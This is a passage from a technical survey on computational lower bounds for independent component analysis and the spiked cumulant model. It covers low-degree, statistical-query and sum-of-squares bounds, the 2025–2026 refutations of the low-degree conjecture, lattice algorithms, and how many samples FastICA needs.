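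This method runs in polynomial time, but it requires much more computation than finding the eigenvector of M. At d = 100, it uses a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix and needs on the order of 10,000 random slices.

### From a rough direction to the best possible error

A rough direction is enough to start a local search, which reaches a much smaller error from the same data. Auddy and Yuan use the update step of FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm. It replaces w by the average of (w·x)³x minus 3w, and then rescales the result to length 1. Let η be the sine of the angle between w and the nearest true direction. Leaving out constants, their analysis shows that each step changes it according to

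new η ≲ √(d/n) + (d/√n) η² + η³

The sampling error of the full cumulant tensor is of order d/√n, but most of it lies in directions that matter little when the error η in w is small, so the update multiplies it by η². The sampling error that remains at η = 0 is only of order √(d/n). Interference between sources adds a term of order η³. If all constants are 1, d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, an initial η of 0.25 falls to about 0.03 after one step and 0.01 after two.

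After order log d steps, the error is of order √(d/n), a rate no estimator can beat. Auddy and Yuan then subtract the source they found, repeat the procedure for the next one, and prove that the accumulated errors do not worsen this rate. If the covariance is unknown, they estimate it on half of the samples and use the estimate to whiten the other half. Limiting computation therefore does not worsen the final error rate once n exceeds a constant times d².

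The same refinement is useful in the spiked cumulant model, where no other source interferes. With d = 100, β = 10 and 100,000 samples, the eigenvector of M is about 16 degrees from v. Refinement reduces this angle to about 1.6 degrees, according to a direct calculation of the noise in the update step.

### Restricting the tests to polynomials

A better algorithm might still work with fewer than d² samples. Theorists study this possibility with the low-degree method, which allows only tests that are polynomials in the data. As before, P is the distribution of the whole data set under the spiked model and Q is pure noise. A polynomial f separates them well if it is large on average under P but fluctuates little under Q. The quantity of interest is the best achievable ratio,

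max over f of degree at most D: E_P[f] / √E_Q[f²]

If f could be any function, the likelihood ratio L would attain the maximum, which would be its norm ‖L‖. If f must be a polynomial of degree at most D, the maximiser is the projection of L onto the space of such polynomials. This projection is called the low-degree likelihood ratio, L^≤D, and the maximum is its norm. If that norm stays bounded, no polynomial of degree at most D reliably separates P from Q.

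The degree D usually grows slightly faster than log n. Mao and Wein explain why this is enough to cover algorithms based on eigenvalues. The trace of an even power of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues raised to that power, so when the power is high, the eigenvalue largest in absolute value dominates. For a d × d matrix, a power of order log d is enough to give the largest absolute eigenvalue up to a constant factor. If the entries of the matrix are polynomials of fixed degree in the data, as they are for M, the trace is a polynomial whose degree is of order log d. Whether failure at this degree rules out every polynomial-time algorithm remains conjectural.

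### Hermite polynomials

The projection is easy to compute with Hermite polynomials, which are the natural building blocks for functions of Gaussian noise. The first five are

h₀(x) = 1, h₁(x) = x, h₂(x) = x² − 1, h₃(x) = x³ − 3x, h₄(x) = x⁴ − 6x² + 3

For a standard Gaussian g, the average of hₘ(g)hₖ(g) is zero when m and k differ, and m! when they are equal. In particular, every Hermite polynomial except h₀ averages to zero under pure noise. For the whole data set, the building blocks are products H of Hermite polynomials, one for each of the nd data entries. These products are orthogonal under Q too, so the squared norm is a sum of separate contributions:

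‖L^≤D‖² = Σ (E_P[H])² / E_Q[H²], over all products H of total degree at most D

The constant product contributes 1. Any further contribution measures how far some average under P differs from its value under pure noise.

Along the spike, the first few averages are simple:

- E[h₁(s)] = 0, since s has mean zero.
- E[h₂(s)] = E[s²] − 1 = 0, since whitening gives s variance 1.
- E[h₃(s)] = 0, since s is symmetric.
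- E[h₄(s)] = E[s⁴] − 6 + 3 = κ4(s), the first non-zero value.

Adding Gaussian noise to the latent variable multiplies each Hermite average by a power of the signal's weight, so E[hₘ(s)] = (β/(1 + β))^(m/2) E[hₘ(ν)].

### Why the threshold is d²

Székely and colleagues derive the threshold by counting the products that can contribute. For a known spike, a product of degree m in the entries of one sample has average E[hₘ(s)] times a product of m entries of v, each of which is ±1/√d. After squaring, a product of total degree m over all samples therefore contributes either zero or about d⁻ᵐ.

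Two conditions remove most products. Every sample that appears must do so with degree at least 4, because the averages at degrees 1, 2 and 3 are zero. A product of total degree m thus involves at most m/4 samples. In addition, the signs of the entries of v are random, so a coordinate that appears an odd number of times in total makes the average vanish. Each coordinate must appear at least twice, which leaves at most m/2 different coordinates. Apart from factors that depend only on m, there are about n^(m/4) ways to choose the samples and d^(m/2) ways to choose the coordinates. Together they contribute

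n^(m/4) · d^(m/2) · d⁻ᵐ = (n/d²)^(m/4)

The full upper bound in the theorem of Székely and colleagues keeps the factors that depend on m:

‖L^≤D‖² ≤ 1 + Σₘ (Λ²β/(1 + β))ᵐ m⁴ᵐ (n/d²)^(m/4), with m running from 1 to D

The constant Λ bounds how fast the Hermite averages of ν grow, and equals 1 when ν is a coin flip. If n = d^θ with θ < 2, then n/d² shrinks as a power of d, while m is at most a power of log n. Every term of the sum therefore goes to zero quickly, and the norm tends to 1, its value when the two distributions are identical.

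For the other direction, they keep only products that have degree 4 in each sample they use. This gives a lower bound that, for large n and d, is

‖L^≤D‖² ≥ [κ4(s)² n / (k d²)]ᵏ, where k is D/4 rounded down

When θ is above 2, n/d² grows as a power of d and outweighs the logarithmic factor k, so the norm diverges. The theorem leaves the case θ = 2 open.

Limiting the degree keeps only low powers of the overlap λ between two random spikes in the earlier formula for ‖L‖², so the rare pairs of identical spikes no longer dominate. For example, the degree-4 part of the squared norm is nκ4(s)²/24 times the average of λ⁴, or about nκ4(s)²/(8d²). At d = 100 and β = 10, this is 0.03 for 1,000 samples and 0.34 for 10,000.

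Mao and Wein prove a matching bound for sparse sources. If ρd exceeds √n by a sufficiently large power of log n, the best ratio is at most 2 for polynomials whose degree is any fixed power of log n. It follows that replacing M with another matrix would not help, because no matrix of polynomial size whose entries are polynomials of fixed degree can detect the spike through its largest absolute eigenvalue with a suitably small error probability. Their algorithm's dependence on the sparsity ρ is therefore optimal for methods of this kind, up to logarithmic factors.

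These bounds are about detection, but they also have implications for recovery, since an accurate estimate w of the spike can be used to test for it. Mao and Wein prove a version of this reduction that needs no fresh samples, provided n is at least a large constant times d. The test compares the average of |w·x| with its value for Gaussian data, about 0.80. Along the spike of a coin-flip model with β = 10, the average is about 0.95.

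For the classical model, Auddy and Yuan state a bound directly for estimation. When n is below a constant times d²/(log d)¹⁰, no estimator made of polynomials of degree up to a constant times log d has an error that goes to zero. Their proof outline compares two fixed mixing matrices. A test designed for those two matrices could tell them apart with a bounded number of samples, so the difficulty must come from averaging over unknown matrices.

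### Impossible, hard and easy

The upper and lower bounds divide the problem into three regimes, usually called impossible, hard and easy (Wein, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*). "Easy" means only that some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds, however sophisticated. The table gives approximate sample sizes for a 64 × 64 image patch, based on the large-d constants for β = 10.

| Regime | Exponent in n = d^θ | Samples at d = 4,096 | Reason |
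|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | θ < 1 | below 3,100 | the likelihood ratio has bounded norm |
| Hard | 1 < θ < 2 | from 5,700 to the order of 10 million | exhaustive search succeeds, low-degree polynomials fail |
| Easy | θ > 2 | above 12 million | the eigenvector of M finds the spike |

The last figure is where M starts to work. The low-degree calculation determines the exponent in d² but not the constant in front, so another efficient algorithm might need several times fewer samples than M.

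Wein describes the same pattern in the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a group of fully connected vertices in a random network. In a network of a million vertices, exhaustive search can identify a group of slightly more than 40, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need a group on the order of 1,000 vertices. Such gaps tend not to appear in classical statistics, where the dimension stays fixed as the number of samples grows.

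### Comparison with spiked matrices and tensors

The spiked Wishart model, in which the spike has a larger variance than other directions, has no such gap in the exponent. Székely and colleagues compute its low-degree norm when n is proportional to d. As the degree increases, the squared norm approaches 1/√(1 − β²n/d) if n is below d/β² and diverges if n is above it. PCA starts to work at this same low-degree threshold. At d = 100 and β = 1, PCA detects the spike from somewhat more than 100 samples before whitening, whereas the method that uses the eigenvector of M after whitening needs more than 80,000.

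The difference follows from the counting argument. Without whitening, a sample can contribute at degree 2, so a product of total degree m can involve m/2 samples instead of m/4. The total contribution becomes (n/d)^(m/2), and the threshold drops to d. More generally, if the first non-zero Hermite average has order k, the same count gives (n/d^(k/2))^(m/k) and a threshold of d^(k/2). A skewed latent variable, with k = 3, would need about d^1.5 samples. The variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 otherwise has zero excess kurtosis, so M cannot be used to find it. Its first non-zero Hermite average has order 6. Mao and Wein report that Rishabh Dudeja and Daniel Hsu later found a degree-six spectral method that works above about d³ samples, with a matching low-degree bound.

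The same exponent k/2 appears in tensor PCA, a standard model for finding structure in arrays with k indices. Each observation is the array of all products of k entries of v, plus independent Gaussian noise in every position. According to Székely and colleagues, the best algorithms need on the order of d^(k/2) observations, which matches the computational lower bound. For k = 4, a simple method averages the observations and rearranges the result into a d² × d² matrix. The signal has size 1 and the noise's largest eigenvalue is of order d/√n, so the signal exceeds the noise once n is well above d².

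The fourth-order cumulant tensor of the spiked cumulant model has the same form. Its entries are κ4(s) times products of four entries of v, and estimating them from n samples adds noise of order 1/√n to each. This noise is dependent across entries because only nd numbers determine all d⁴ of them. In tensor PCA, the noise is independent and reaches at most order √(d/n) in any direction, so exhaustive search on the averaged tensor needs only order d observations. In ICA, the dependence creates the spurious peaks at individual data points, which can make the same search fail below order d² samples.

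## How strong is the evidence that no efficient algorithm does better?

Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm needs about d² samples to find the spike. The evidence consists of theorems about restricted classes of algorithms. Some of these classes, including low-degree polynomials, fail below d² samples. A general conjecture would have extended such results to all polynomial-time algorithms, but its standard form was disproved in July 2026. None of the counterexamples gives a faster algorithm for the spiked cumulant model at ordinary noise levels, so the gap is still the best guess for this model, though that guess can no longer rest on the standard conjecture.

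### Why an outright proof is out of reach

An unconditional proof that the gap is real would also prove that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the spike from order d samples is a search with an easy check, because computing the likelihood score Λ(w) of one candidate takes about nd operations. If P equalled NP, every search with an efficient check would have an efficient algorithm, and the gap would disappear.

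Even if P differs from NP, the problem could still be easy on random data of the kind studied here, because the hard inputs could be few and contrived. Theorists therefore prove limits for particular classes of algorithms rather than for all efficient algorithms.

### Algorithms that only ask for averages

A statistical query algorithm submits a function q with values between −1 and 1 and receives the mean of q(x), with an error of up to τ that an adversary may choose. It has no access to individual samples. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to roughly 1/τ² samples. Moment methods and many local searches fit this description.

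In 2017, Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart proved the basic lower bound for data that are Gaussian except along one hidden direction. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) restates the bound and describes its applications. If the first m moments along the hidden direction match those of a Gaussian, an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−(m+1)/4). The coin-flip model matches three moments, so the tolerance is about 1/d. That corresponds to d² samples, so this bound does give the threshold.

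The 2017 theorem requires the average squared likelihood ratio of one sample to be finite, and for β = 10 this average is 1.93. The 2024 theorem does not require this but covers only even m. For this model that means m = 2, which gives a bound of only about d samples, so the 2017 theorem is stronger here.

The proof works with one query q at a time. For almost every direction v, replacing pure noise with spiked data changes the mean of q by less than the tolerance. The adversary can then answer with q's mean under pure noise, which rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible directions.

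A single query shows that 1/d is the right tolerance for detection. The variance of |x|² is 2d under pure noise and 2d + κ4(s) under the spiked model. For d = 100 and β = 10, these variances are 200 and 198.35. Because of this difference, the mean of a bounded function of |x|² can change by order 1/d between the two models. With about 31,000 real samples, the difference in variance equals one standard error.

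Wein considers statistical queries less reliable than low-degree polynomials as a guide to problems of this kind, because adversarial errors can be much more harmful than sampling errors. Suppose each entry of a d × d matrix has an error of size ε. Independent random errors move its largest eigenvalue by at most about 2√d ε, but an adversary who gives every error the same sign can move it by dε. In tensor PCA, statistical query algorithms therefore need more samples than the best known algorithms use. Wein also describes a theorem that, under reasonable assumptions, the standard proof techniques for statistical queries and low-degree polynomials are equivalent, so their agreement on d² does not amount to two independent confirmations.

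### Sum-of-squares programs

Sum-of-squares algorithms are a stronger class in many settings, and they do use the individual samples. Instead of searching for v directly, they look for a table of numbers that could be the averages of v₁, v₁v₂ and all other products of up to D entries of v, over some imagined distribution of spikes. The table must satisfy several constraints:

- The average of 1 is 1, and each vᵢ² equals 1/d.
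- The square of any polynomial of degree at most D/2 has a non-negative average.
- The Hermite averages of the projections v·x over the samples are close to those of the planted distribution.

Finding such a table is a convex problem that can be solved in time roughly d raised to a multiple of D. If no such table exists, that proves the data contain no spike of the specified kind.

*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) proves that, given fewer than d^((1−ε)k/2) samples of pure noise, the program cannot rule out a spike. Here the k-th moment is the first that differs from the Gaussian one, and the result holds for any fixed ε > 0. For k = 4, the bound is d^(2(1−ε)). The paper applies the theorem to mixtures of two Gaussians with a common unknown covariance, a family that includes the coin-flip model. An earlier bound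 for noiseless ±1 values reached only d^1.5.

The theorem covers degrees D that grow more slowly than √(log d / log log d). This rules out every fixed degree, but the expression is only a little above 2 when d is a million. The result applies to large dimensions, so it gives little evidence about what a particular degree could do on a data set of practical size.

As Wein points out, refuting the presence of a spike can be harder than detecting one, so failure to refute need not imply failure to detect. But the table in this proof is built from the same comparison of planted and pure-noise data that underlies the low-degree bound, so the proof also provides evidence about detection, though again not independent evidence.

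### Limits on memory, and polynomials with a threshold

Rishabh Dudeja and Daniel Hsu give lower bounds for algorithms with limited memory that involve the amount of memory, the number of passes over the data and the number of samples. *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) cites this approach as one of several that support a hard regime in tensor PCA. The eigenvector method, for example, can trade memory for passes. At d = 100, it can store the 10,000 entries of M, or store a vector of 100 numbers and go through the data again for each multiplication by M. Polynomial-time algorithms may use any polynomial amount of memory and any polynomial number of passes, so these bounds alone do not place their threshold at d².

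A polynomial threshold test classifies the data as spiked whenever a polynomial of the data is positive. The low-degree bounds of the previous section rule out only polynomials whose means under the spiked model and under noise are far apart relative to their standard deviation. A polynomial can fail that criterion because rare outliers inflate its variance, even though its sign still distinguishes the spiked model from noise well.

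In *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) prove the first substantial lower bound for polynomial threshold tests. If m moments match, with m even, and the test uses fewer than d^((1/4−c)m) samples for a fixed c > 0, its probability of a positive result differs by at most 0.11 between spiked data and noise, unless the polynomial's degree grows as a power of d. For the coin-flip model, m = 2 gives a bound of about √d samples, which is too few for any test to work. The theorem is therefore informative only for variants with more matched moments, such as m = 6, where the bound is about d^1.5.

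For a specially constructed distribution, the paper gives a threshold test of degree about log d that succeeds with roughly d^(m/4) samples, although the low-degree and statistical-query bounds suggest that about d^(m/2) are needed. The weaker exponent is therefore not just a defect of the proof, since polynomials can do better than the usual low-degree criterion predicts. These theorems leave open whether some threshold test detects the coin-flip spike with, for example, d^1.5 samples.

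| Class of algorithms | Bound for the coin-flip model | Gives the d² threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials | fail at n = d^θ for θ < 2 | yes |
| Statistical queries | need a tolerance equivalent to about d² samples | yes |
| Sum-of-squares | cannot refute a spike at n = d^θ for θ < 2 | yes, for refutation |
| Limited memory | depends on memory and passes | no |
| Polynomial threshold tests | fail below about √d samples | no |

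### The conjecture that was meant to cover everything else

Samuel Hopkins proposed a general conjecture in his 2018 PhD thesis. The version for graphs concerns a purely random graph on N vertices, in which every edge is an independent fair coin flip, and a planted distribution that doesn't change when the vertices are relabeled. Suppose that, for some c > 0, polynomials of degree (log N)^(1+c) have bounded advantage, meaning that their means under the two distributions differ by at most a constant number of standard deviations under the random graph. Then, according to the conjecture, no polynomial-time test can reliably distinguish the random graph from a noisy version of the planted one, in which a fixed fraction of edges has been replaced by fresh coin flips.

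The noise condition excludes a known exception, random linear equations modulo 2 that each involve three of N unknowns. Low-degree polynomials need about N^1.5 equations to tell whether the right-hand sides come from a hidden solution, while Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than N. But Gaussian elimination fails once a small fraction of the equations are wrong. The symmetry condition excludes a second kind of exception, in which an error-correcting code hides a message in fixed positions.

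In *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (May 2025), Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues refuted a broader form of the conjecture, which links higher polynomial degrees to longer running times. They hid a code based on polynomial interpolation in a graph and shuffled the vertices. Polynomials of degree up to a power of N have zero advantage, which under the conjecture should mean nearly exponential running time. However, a decoding algorithm recognises the noisy graphs in quasi-polynomial time, N^(O(log N)).

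The same idea already gave a polynomial-time counterexample for rectangular tables. This case is relevant to ICA, whose data form a table of n samples by d coordinates, with separate symmetries for rows and columns. The paper also constructs random matrices whose largest eigenvalue distinguishes the planted distribution from the null, although low-degree polynomials fail to do so. The matrix entries are not independent under the null, so this example is outside Hopkins's conjecture, but it shows that the usual argument that polynomials can approximate eigenvalue methods has exceptions.

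### How Mao's construction works

Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved the standard form. The construction produces graphs that look perfectly random in every small part but contain a strong algebraic regularity as a whole:

1. Each vertex gets a string of order log N bits. From it, one computes a longer vector of order (log N)^r bits, where r is at least 3 and each bit is a polynomial of degree at most r in the string, with arithmetic modulo 2.
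2. A random bilinear rule turns any two of these vectors into one bit, which decides whether the two vertices are connected. A random shuffle then hides the labels.
3. The strings are chosen so that any small set of the vectors is linearly independent. The rule then gives independent fair bits on that set, so any collection of up to order (log N)^(r−1) edges has exactly the same distribution as in a random graph. Polynomials up to that degree have zero advantage.

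To detect the regularity, Mao chooses a number of anchor vertices proportional to log N. The edge from any other vertex to an anchor is a polynomial in that vertex's string. Products of several such edges are polynomials of somewhat higher degree, and they all belong to a space of small dimension. Mao puts these products in a matrix with one column for each of about √N vertices. In the planted graph, the matrix has more columns than the space has dimensions, so the columns are linearly dependent. In a random graph they are almost always independent, so Gaussian elimination distinguishes the two cases.

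Ordinary Gaussian elimination fails under noise, but this test still works because each column depends on only a few edges. With 40 anchors and 1% of edges resampled, about 67% of the columns remain intact. For large N and a small enough noise rate, the intact columns still outnumber the dimensions of the polynomial space, so they remain linearly dependent whatever happens to the other columns. The test runs in time proportional to N², the size of the graph.

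The extension to Gaussian data replaces each bit with a Gaussian number whose sign encodes the bit and whose size is random. Pure noise then becomes a table of independent standard Gaussians, as in ICA, and low-degree polynomials still have zero advantage. Adding weak Gaussian noise leaves most signs correct, so reading off the signs returns the graph with a few random errors, and the rank test still works despite them.

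Mao's statement on the use of AI describes how the proof arose. GPT 5.4's first answer was that the proposed codes could not have both the required symmetry and an efficient decoder. Mao then tried to separate the distributions by eigenvalues, and later gave GPT 5.6 the idea of selecting evaluation points so that small sets are independent. Several rounds of discussion led to the final construction and the rank argument. GPT 6 later helped reduce the running time from polynomial to linear in the input size. Mao checked and simplified every proof.

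### A failure without algebra

A simpler counterexample in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (March 2026) inspired Mao's work. In its null distribution, each sample is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale. In the planted version, a small fraction of the samples lies in a very low-dimensional subspace, or even exactly at the origin.

If d = 10,000 and 1% of the samples are placed at the origin, roughly nine of about 920 samples are zero, which is easy to see by inspecting the data. Yet low-degree polynomials have only a bounded advantage, even at degrees that grow as a power of d. Polynomials of moderate degree are sensitive to unusually large values but much less sensitive to a small cluster in one place. Checking directly for zeros also tolerates noise, since one can count samples close to the origin instead of exactly there.

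The null distribution does not have independent coordinates, so this example also violates one of Hopkins's conditions. But researchers have often applied the low-degree method outside those conditions, and this problem is much more natural than a shuffled code.

The trick does not work for a single spike. Even without noise, the samples of the coin-flip model lie on two hyperplanes of dimension d − 1. Detecting either hyperplane this way requires d + 1 samples that all lie on it, and d + 1 random samples lie on the same hyperplane with probability 2⁻ᵈ. By contrast, two samples on the same line are enough to suggest a subspace of dimension 1.

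### What the counterexamples leave standing

Before 2025, one could argue that efficient algorithms fail below d² samples because low-degree polynomials fail there and ICA resembles the problems in Hopkins's conjecture. That conclusion no longer follows. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains efficiently detectable under noise, but finding a natural condition that does this is an open problem.

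Some researchers now state the assumption for one model at a time. Tang and colleagues consider a family of whitened single-spike models built like the spiked cumulant model. They conjecture that a bounded low-degree norm at degrees of order (log d)² rules out reliable polynomial-time tests in that family. The conjecture is precise and refutable, but it assumes most of what one would like to derive.

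The remaining evidence is the low-degree method's track record. Wein lists dozens of problems in which low-degree polynomials match the best known algorithms, including the spiked cumulant model. After Mao's disproof, Carpentier and Verzelen wrote in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (November 2026) that low-degree failure remains one of the most convincing signs of a computational barrier. That seems reasonable for the spiked cumulant model, because the counterexamples rely on structure that their designers built in, either an error-correcting code or a concentration of samples in a very small region. The spiked cumulant model has neither, although algorithms can exploit its algebraic structure in the noiseless limit.

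### Without noise, the gap disappears

As β grows, the Gaussian part of the projection s = v·x vanishes and s becomes exactly +1 or −1. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), by Ilias Zadik and co-authors, and separate work by Diakonikolas and Kane give polynomial-time algorithms that then recover v from about d samples. The main steps are short:

1. Take d + 1 samples. Because they lie in d dimensions, there are numbers c₁, …, c_(d+1), not all zero, with c₁x₁ + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0. Linear algebra finds them.
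2. Taking the inner product with v gives c₁ν₁ + … + c_(d+1)ν_(d+1) = 0, where each νᵢ is +1 or −1. The direction v has dropped out, and only the signs are unknown.
3. With enough digits in the cᵢ, only the true signs and their negatives satisfy the equation. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm for lattice reduction, which searches for short integer vectors, finds them in polynomial time.
4. Once the signs are known, d of the equations v·xᵢ = νᵢ determine v.

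At d = 100, this algorithm needs 101 samples, whereas the eigenvector of M becomes informative only at about 5,000 samples when κ4(s) = −2. The low-degree, statistical-query and sum-of-squares frameworks do not capture this algorithm.

Even exponentially small noise breaks the method. With noise, the sum in step 2 is no longer exactly zero. LLL only guarantees a vector within an exponential factor of the shortest one, so the equation must be accurate enough to rule out longer integer vectors. There are roughly 2^(d²/2) of these for d + 1 samples, so each coefficient needs on the order of d² correct binary digits. Additional samples provide more equations and relax this requirement, but the tolerable noise is still exponentially small in d. Even a noise level of 2⁻ᵈ is about 10⁻³⁰ at d = 100, which would require β to be about 10⁶⁰. By comparison, the noise along the spike has a standard deviation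 of 0.30 at β = 10.

The usual Gaussian noise condition is easy to check in this model. Multiplying every sample by √(1 − ε) and adding independent Gaussian noise of variance ε lowers β along v and leaves the distribution in directions orthogonal to v unchanged. With ε = 1/11, this turns the noiseless coin-flip model into exactly the model with β = 10, so any algorithm for β = 10 must tolerate far more noise than lattice reduction can.

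Lattices also provide evidence in the opposite direction. In the learning with errors problem, the task is to recover a secret vector from linear equations modulo an integer, each with a small error. Some encryption schemes rely on the assumption that this is hard. In the continuous version, the inputs are Gaussian vectors x, and each comes with the fractional part of a multiple of w·x plus noise, where w is the secret vector. Inputs that share a value lie near equally spaced parallel hyperplanes, like Gaussian pancakes with many layers. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their sum-of-squares paper that reductions from learning with errors establish hardness for certain mixtures of Gaussians, if learning with errors is hard enough.

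The cryptographic results do not establish the d² threshold for two slabs. They are meant to rule out polynomial-time algorithms with any polynomial number of samples, but for two slabs the eigenvector of M already succeeds above d². The same limitation applies to any fixed number of slabs. A mixture of k equally thick slabs can match at most 2k − 1 moments, which puts the low-degree threshold at dᵏ, and this is still polynomial in d when k is fixed. Only mixtures whose number of slabs grows with d can be hard in the cryptographic sense.

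### Can detection be harder than estimation?

Extending detection bounds to recovery requires turning an accurate estimate into a test, which efficient algorithms cannot always do. Tang and colleagues describe a setting where this problem arises, in which they estimate the whole fourth-order cumulant tensor C and measure the error by its spectral norm, the largest value the error tensor takes when multiplied by four unit vectors.

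For n between d² and d³, the ordinary sample cumulant tensor has an error of order d²/n in this norm. Their low-degree calculation and model-specific conjecture together imply that no efficient test detects a certain family of tensors whose norm is about √(d²/n), up to logarithmic factors. The norm of these tensors is larger than the sample tensor's error. For example, with d = 100 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 0.1, while the tensors that no efficient test would detect have norm 0.32.

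This would be a contradiction if running time were unlimited, because one could compute the norm of the estimated tensor and check whether it is closer to 0 or to 0.32. But computing the spectral norm of a general tensor of order three or higher is NP-hard. An algorithm can estimate C accurately in this norm without being able to find the direction in which C is large.

Each tensor in the hard family has a single spike, with strength slightly below the level at which the eigenvector of M starts to work. The reversal arises when the task is to estimate the tensor. If the task is to estimate a direction instead, the kurtosis test on fresh samples requires only a single average and avoids the NP-hard norm. For a single spike, efficient recovery of the direction therefore still gives efficient detection if the fresh sample is large enough to measure that kurtosis, so hardness of detection remains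 evidence for hardness of recovery.

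## How many samples does FastICA need?

FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs many more samples than the d² at which the best efficient methods start to work. Ricci and colleagues put the requirement at d⁴, but their theorem covers only a single step from a random start, and FastICA normally takes several. A simple calculation suggests that about d³ samples are enough over a few steps, and a good starting point lowers the requirement to about d².

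### The update

FastICA searches for an extreme value of the average contrast G(w·x). It starts from a random unit vector w on whitened data and repeats two operations:

w̃ = average of [x G′(w·x)] − average of [G″(w·x)] · w

new w = w̃ / |w̃|

G′ and G″ are the first and second derivatives of G, and the averages run over the n samples. The first term of w̃ is the gradient of the average contrast. Ricci and colleagues call the second the regularisation term. Near a solution, it makes the error after each step proportional to the square of the previous error, which is why the algorithm is fast. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) give the derivation in *Independent Component Analysis*.

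Three contrast functions are common:

| Contrast G(s) | Derivative G′(s) | G′ at s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −exp(−s²/2) | s exp(−s²/2) | practically 0 |
| log cosh(as)/a, with a between 1 and 2 | tanh(as) | 1 |
| s⁴ − 3 (kurtosis) | 4s³ | 4,000 |

The derivative determines how much weight a sample has in the gradient. With kurtosis, one extreme sample can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, so practitioners usually prefer the other two. The Python library scikit-learn uses log cosh by default.

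### With infinite data, one step is enough

The kurtosis contrast shows most clearly what the two terms do. In the spiked cumulant model with unlimited data, and after division by 4, the gradient term is

average of [(w·x)³ x] = 3w + κ4(s) α³ v

The regularisation term subtracts exactly 3w, which leaves a multiple of v. A single step therefore reaches v or −v, however small the initial overlap α was.

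Without the subtraction, the spike would hardly affect the result. At d = 100 and β = 10, a typical start has α = 0.1. The vector 3w then has length 3, while the term along v has length 0.00165. After rescaling, the overlap is 0.0995, slightly below the initial 0.1.

Ricci and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the other contrasts. With infinite data, the squared overlap after one step tends to 1 as d grows. Without the regularisation term, it stays of order 1/d, as for a random direction. This is because, for Gaussian inputs, the average of x G′(w·x) equals the average of G″(w·x) times w, so the two terms of the update cancel on pure noise and leave only the contribution of the spike. The regularisation term was introduced to speed up convergence near the solution, but FastICA also needs it to leave the starting point.

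### One step on a finite sample

With n samples the cancellation is only approximate, and the error can hide the spike. The main theorem of Ricci and colleagues on FastICA describes how large the overlap can be after one step. It depends on the information exponent k*, the order of the first non-zero term when the population loss is written as a series in α. For the spiked cumulant model k* = 4, and the theorem gives three ranges:

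| Number of samples | Squared overlap after one step |
|---|---|
| from d² to just below d³ | at most of order 1/d, up to logarithms |
| n = d^(4−δ), with δ between 0 and 1 | at most of order 1/d^δ |
| of order d⁴ | tends to 1 |

In the middle range, one step can increase the overlap, but the overlap still shrinks to zero as d grows. At n = d^3.5, for example, it is at most of order d^(−1/4), which is about 0.32 at d = 100.

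The theorem assumes an even contrast function with bounded derivatives. This covers the exponential and log cosh contrasts but not kurtosis. It also requires the latent variable to have light tails, although simulations with a Laplace latent variable gave similar results.

### Where d³ and d⁴ come from

Both powers follow from comparing the sizes of signal and noise in w̃. We can ignore constant factors at first:

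1. The signal is a vector along v of length α³. At a random start α is about 1/√d, so this length is d^(−3/2).
2. Each coordinate of w̃ is an average over n samples, so its error is about 1/√n.
3. There are d coordinates, so the noise vector as a whole has length √(d/n).

The signal exceeds the noise along v when d^(−3/2) > 1/√n, or n > d³. It exceeds the noise across the whole vector when d^(−3/2) > √(d/n), or n > d⁴. One step needs n > d⁴ because the overlap after rescaling depends on the whole vector.

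For d = 100, the signal has length 0.001:

| Samples | Noise along v | Total noise | Overlap after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ (d²) | 0.01 | 0.1 | about 0.1, almost all of it chance |
| 10⁶ (d³) | 0.001 | 0.01 | about 0.1 from the signal, plus a chance part of similar size |
| 10⁸ (d⁴) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | about 0.7 |

The last row differs slightly from the theorem, in which the overlap tends to 1 when n is of order d⁴. Signal and total noise are of the same size at that n, so the overlap after one step should approach a constant below 1, and get close to 1 only when n is much larger than d⁴. The difference matters little in practice because a second step removes most of the remaining error.

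### The simulations

Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on the spiked cumulant model with d = 50, β = 15 and the exponential contrast. They drew a fresh batch of samples for each of four steps, fixed the initial overlap at 1/√d (about 0.14), and averaged over 15 runs.

With d² = 2,500 samples per batch, the overlap stayed near its starting value. With d⁴ = 6.25 million samples, FastICA found the spike within a few steps. With d^3.2, about 273,000 samples, it made progress, but slowly and with large differences between runs. Batches of d^3.5 and d^3.8 samples also gave large fluctuations.

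In a further experiment, FastICA failed to recover a skewed latent variable. The variable was 0 half of the time, −1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, which gives it mean 0, variance 1, a third cumulant of 1 and an excess kurtosis of 0. Low-degree methods should need only about d^1.5 samples for such a variable. FastICA failed because it used an even contrast function, which is insensitive to odd cumulants. The first nonzero even term is of order 6, so by the theorem a single step requires d⁶ samples.

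### What happens over several steps

The d^3.2 simulation suggests that d⁴ samples are not necessary. We can examine this heuristically by repeating the one-step calculation with a fresh batch each time, though this does not prove a theorem about FastICA.

While the noise dominates w̃, one step changes the signal part of the overlap according to

new α ≈ α³ √(n/d)

The overlap grows if the new value is larger than the old one, that is, if α²√(n/d) > 1. This is the same as

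n > d/α⁴

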